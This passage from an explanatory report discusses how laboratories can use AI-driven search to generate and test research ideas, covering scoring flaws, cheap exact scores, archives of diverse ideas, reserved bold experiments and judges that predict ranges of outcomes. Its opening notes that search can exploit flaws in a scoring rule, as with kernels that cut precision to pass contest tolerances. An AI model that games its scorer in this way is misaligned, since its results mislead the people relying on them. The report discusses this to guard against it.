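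Repeating a test doesn't correct a flaw in its scoring, because an idea that exploits the flaw will score well every time. The more weight an objective gives to the highest score, the more strongly it reinforces such an idea. TTT-Discover's kernels show how a search can approach the limits of what the rules allow. Expert reviewers noted that the kernels save time by storing some values at lower precision. This was within the contest's tolerances, but the reviewers warned that it could make calculations unstable in full-scale use. The laboratory therefore needs to check winning ideas with a test that the generator wasn't trained on, which is practical because there are few winners.

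The successful tests also had cheap and nearly exact scores. Ramasubramanian and colleagues timed programs on a simulated processor, which gives the same result every time, and ran each program against a set of test cases. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made 25,600 attempts at each problem for about $500 in model costs. Lin and colleagues estimate that testing a single proposal for training language models could cost more than $500.

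Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their method currently works only for problems with continuous rewards, and that the most important next step is extending it to problems where success is rare or yes-or-no. Much of the research that might produce a breakthrough is of this type, or has no automatic score at all.

### Archives, reserved trials and predicted ranges

A laboratory can combine any of these objectives with measures that keep bold ideas available.

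**Archives of diverse ideas** keep the best example of each type of idea as well as the best overall. This protects ideas that need several rounds of refinement before they beat the current leader. For example, Prime Intellect's agents abandoned the optimizer SOAP in one session but used it in their final record. The archive needs to group ideas by how they work, not by how they are worded.

A laboratory can also reserve a fixed share of its experiments for bold ideas, whatever the generator has learned. If it reserves 40 of the 200 experiments in each round, it has an 18% chance of at least one breakthrough per round at the running example's success rate of 1 in 200. If bold ideas were worthless, the reserve would lower the payoff from safe ideas by a fifth. After 15 rounds without a breakthrough, the laboratory would have good reason to reduce the share, because 600 failures in a row would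 have only a 5% probability at the assumed success rate.

A judge that predicts a range of outcomes gives a laboratory more information than one that predicts only the expected payoff. Ramasubramanian and colleagues describe two existing methods. Ordinal regression estimates the chance that a result will exceed each of several levels, and distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of future rewards.

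With such a judge, the laboratory could calculate an idea's average payoff when gains add up, and how much the idea adds to the best result when only the best result counts. But the judge would still have to learn the small probabilities of very large payoffs from few breakthroughs. The reserved experiments would help by providing results for bold ideas that the generator would otherwise have stopped proposing.
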